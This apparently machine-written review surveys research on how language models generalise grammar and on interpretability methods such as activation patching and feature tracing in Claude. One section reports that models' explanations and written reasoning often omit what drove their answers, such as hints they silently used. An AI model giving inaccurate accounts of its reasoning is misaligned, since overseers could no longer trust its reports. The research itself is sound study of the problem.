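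Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are much rarer than phrases like "five beautiful days". They trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words, in which 2,448 sentences contained the rarer construction. To pass a test item, a model had to prefer a correct phrase to all four altered versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would pass 6.25 per cent of items.

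Models trained on the full corpus passed 70 per cent of the items, and those trained without the 2,448 sentences passed 47 per cent. Simple programs that only counted sequences of two or four words passed none, even with the full corpus. The researchers' search might have missed some examples. They therefore also trained models on a corpus with 300 scrambled versions in place of correct ones, to outweigh any correct examples that remained, and the results hardly changed.

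The models must have learned the construction from something else. Misra and Mahowald also deleted phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "6 months is a long time", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. This reduced the models' performance more than deleting a larger amount of random text. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although their wording is the closest to the missing construction. This is evidence against the models using an analogy based only on shared words, but they could still be using one based on a more abstract similarity.

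### A preference with several sources

English speakers can say "I gave the dog a bone" or "I gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, tested where language models get this preference. They trained small models on about 88 million words, in which they manipulated the 66,822 sentences of this kind that they had detected. The table shows how the models' preference for the "gave the dog a bone" form correlated with the length of the recipient relative to the thing given. A negative correlation means that a model tends to put the shorter phrase first, as people do.

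| Sentences of this kind in the training data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Each one in both orders | −0.33 |
| All deleted | −0.24 |
| All in the opposite order | 0.03 |

The direct examples affected the preference, since reversing them cancelled it. But the models still favored putting the shorter phrase first when trained on almost no such sentences. How much of the preference remained depends on the measure. The correlation stayed above half its original size, while the effect of length fell from −0.174 to −0.048 in a regression that also included the verb and whether the phrases referred to living things.

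Yao and colleagues suspected that the rest came from English in general, which often puts short phrases before long ones. They deleted all sentences with two phrases after the verb and rearranged the phrases within the remaining sentences. Models trained on a version with short phrases first still preferred the shorter phrase first. The preference weakened when the order was random, and reversed when the training text put long phrases first and the main word of each phrase last.

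### Finding the evidence without guessing

Both studies could test only evidence the researchers had thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how much each of 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences had contributed to a model's preferences about 15 points of grammar. They used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, the effect of giving one training sentence more or less weight. Roughly, a sentence is influential if training on it adjusts the model in a direction that would strengthen the preference.

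For each point of grammar, researchers set aside the sentences that contained the construction and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. After retraining, accuracy fell further than when they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. One test was whether a model chose *themselves* or *itself* correctly when another noun came between the pronoun and its subject. The influential sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has no such noun.

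Some of the drops are less impressive than they look, because the largest were generally for preferences the models had barely learned, including one with 31 per cent accuracy where guessing would give 50. The test sentences also came from the same templates as the sentences used to measure influence. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect of deleting direct evidence, and notes that sentences classed as indirect evidence may still provide important cues.

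### What retraining leaves open

Filtered-corpus training can show what evidence a model needed to learn something, but not what steps the trained model takes when it answers. Suppose researchers trained a new model without any passages about homemade bread, cookies and soap, and it, unlike the original, did not say that homemade money is money. The original model might have used analogy, but this result would not establish that, because a model that composes the phrase's meaning from its words also needs such passages to learn what *homemade* means. Without them, it might take the word to mean "imitation" and answer no. To rule this out, the researchers would have to check that the new model still understood *homemade* in other sentences.

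The new model may also have learned differently than the original did. Misra and Mahowald found that deleting related phrases had much less effect when the training data still contained "a beautiful five days" and similar examples. Related phrases can therefore be enough to teach the construction, even if a model trained with direct examples depends less on those phrases.

The compute needed for training is another limit. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with only 67 million parameters each, which took most of the roughly 5,700 GPU-hours they used. Few researchers could do the same with a model the size of Llama 3 70B.

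### Changing activity inside a network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, every word or piece of a word has a vector that the next layer uses. Researchers can overwrite some of the numbers in these vectors while the model runs. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the usual method, activation patching, which takes three runs:

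1. Run the model on the original prompt and record its internal activity.
2. Run it on a changed prompt and record that activity too.
3. Run one of the prompts again, but overwrite one part of the activity with the values from the other run.

If the answer changes towards the other prompt's answer, the overwritten part carried information that the answer depended on.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) uses patching to trace how Phi-2, a small language model, processes the words *hot dog*. Phi-2 normally continued the test sentence as if it were about food ("too spicy for the child"). When the researchers overwrote the early vector for *dog* with its value from *cold dog*, the continuation became "panting heavily". Overwriting *hot* had no effect, because the first layer had already copied its information to *dog*. In later layers, the food meaning had moved to the next word, *was*. The experiment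 shows where a model combines an adjective and a noun, but *hot dog* is a poor example of composition because it is a fixed expression whose meaning the model has to memorise.

The result of an intervention also depends on the replacement values. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons (single units of the network) that affected how a small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries, the answers barely changed. The neurons had been nearly as active for one country as for another, so the model relied on them without using them to tell Paris from Stockholm. The effect of zeroing them therefore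 does not show that they stored the capitals.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to approximate Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They traced how these features affect one another, then tested their explanations by altering Claude's own internals.

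For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with *Austin*. When researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered *Sacramento*. This is good evidence that Claude first works out the state and then its capital. They also found signs of a shortcut working alongside these two steps, so a single answer can come from two processes at once.

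For 36 + 59, the team found two pathways working in parallel in Claude. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Both methods give 95, so nobody could have told from correct answers alone which one Claude used.

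The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in texts that contain no sums. One text cited volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced these features with those for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the features determine the last digit.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a different account, based on three mid-sized models, in which the models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a method like turning the hands of a clock. On a dial marked 0 to 9, a hand that starts at 0 and moves 6 marks, then 9 more, ends on 5. The two accounts may describe different methods, or similar ones at different levels of detail.

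The evidence from Claude is also limited. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude's explanation was wrong because it learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and most people who explain a sum describe carrying. Nothing in this training requires the explanation to match what the network does.

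The reasoning that a model writes before it answers can leave out what influenced the answer, although it might be more reliable than an explanation written afterwards because the model can use it to reach the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint says so. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, in which simple classifiers predicted whether a model would use a hint from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Their predictions were as accurate as those of a language model that read all of the reasoning.

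A model might explain that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because people can still wear it round their necks. It could give this explanation whether it had combined the meanings of "counterfeit" and "scarf" or answered by analogy with counterfeit handbags. Researchers learn more by editing the written reasoning than by reading it. If they insert a mistake into one step and the final answer stays the same, the answer probably did not depend on that step.

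### Constructions and adjectives

The best internal evidence about how models generalise grammar concerns sentences like "I know who the man liked", where *who* comes early and leaves a gap after *liked*. Other constructions have a similar gap, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models handle seven such constructions in the same way. Their method changes a vector only along one direction. If **b** is the vector for a sentence without a gap, **s** is the vector for a sentence with one, and **a** is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

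**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**.

For example, if **b** = (2, 5), **s** = (7, 1) and **a** = (1, 0), the result is (7, 5). The first number now comes from **s**, and the second is unchanged.

The researchers trained **a** so that the edit made a model treat a sentence without a gap as if it had one. They then applied the same edit to constructions they had not used in training, where it worked much better than on two control tasks, one of which was choosing between *is* and *are*. This suggests that the models use something common to these constructions.

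Critics of this method argue that a trained edit can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. But *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used ordinary activation patching, which involves no training, and also found a shared mechanism in two Gemma 3 models.

There is much less evidence about adjectives and nouns. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 12 models questions such as whether "The alleged thief was arrested" implies that the thief was arrested. For two of their three tasks, they also trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from the models' internal activity. The classifiers did better than chance across models and layers, even where the models did badly. On one task, the version of Llama 2 7B trained to follow instructions scored 18 out of 100, compared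 with 78 for the base model.

Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not use the information the classifiers found. A classifier might also succeed just by detecting the word *alleged*, much as the majority baseline in the model study succeeded by using only the adjective.

No published study appears to have intervened on a model's internals while it answered questions about phrases like *fake crowd* or *counterfeit scarf*. A researcher could adapt the method of Boguraev and colleagues by finding a direction that separates things that need an official issuer, such as passports and stamps, from things that don't, such as baskets and scarves, and then shifting the model's representation of *money* toward the second group. If the model then classified homemade money as money, its answer would depend on something like the need for an issuer. But the edit would also make *money* more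 like *scarf*, so a model that uses analogy might change its answer too.

### Several explanations for one network

Anderson argued that theories proposing different internal processes can predict the same behaviour. A similar problem remains when researchers can inspect and alter every part of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inner layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit (a part of the network that might compute XOR by itself).

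The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a combination of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also took two specific algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The total of 45,543 probably overstates the number of different processes, since two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are the more serious problem, because they mean a successful intervention may not show which algorithm the network uses.

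Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, but more in larger networks. The problem also occurs in real language models, so it isn't confined to tiny networks with a single easy task. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Changing 12 neurons could make a model give the intermediate answer, Simba, instead. In 17 of the 28 cases where such a change worked, changing either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to produce the intermediate answer.

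Another reply is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and extracted 75 circuits from them. Circuits found using common words differed from those found using rare words, but each kind largely worked on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

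Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found a case where this reply fails. He extracted circuits from GPT-2 using thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published code. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost unrelated (κ = 0.015). The most common conclusion was that the early layers contributed most, and the second most common was that the late layers did. The circuits still contained some information, since the conclusions varied less than those from random circuits of the same size. Researchers should therefore repeat an analysis with different reasonable settings and rely on the findings that persist.

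Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps them predict and control a model. That may be enough for an engineer, but it does not show whether a model composes meanings as people do. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's activity and to justify leaving any part out.

Interventions can still rule out explanations that fit all of the model's answers. If the model had still answered *Austin* after researchers swapped its Texas features for California ones, that result would have counted against the two-step explanation, even though the explanation predicts the right capital.

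Internal evidence is more convincing when it also explains a model's mistakes. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) argues that language models look only one digit ahead to determine whether to carry. In 445 + 355, the tens add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units. A model that writes the hundreds digit first would therefore need to look two digits ahead. The models in the study failed on exactly this kind of sum, and an intervention revealed a pathway that detects carries from the next digit. A person who adds from right to left would have no special trouble with these sums, so performance on them can distinguish the two methods even without access to the model's internals.
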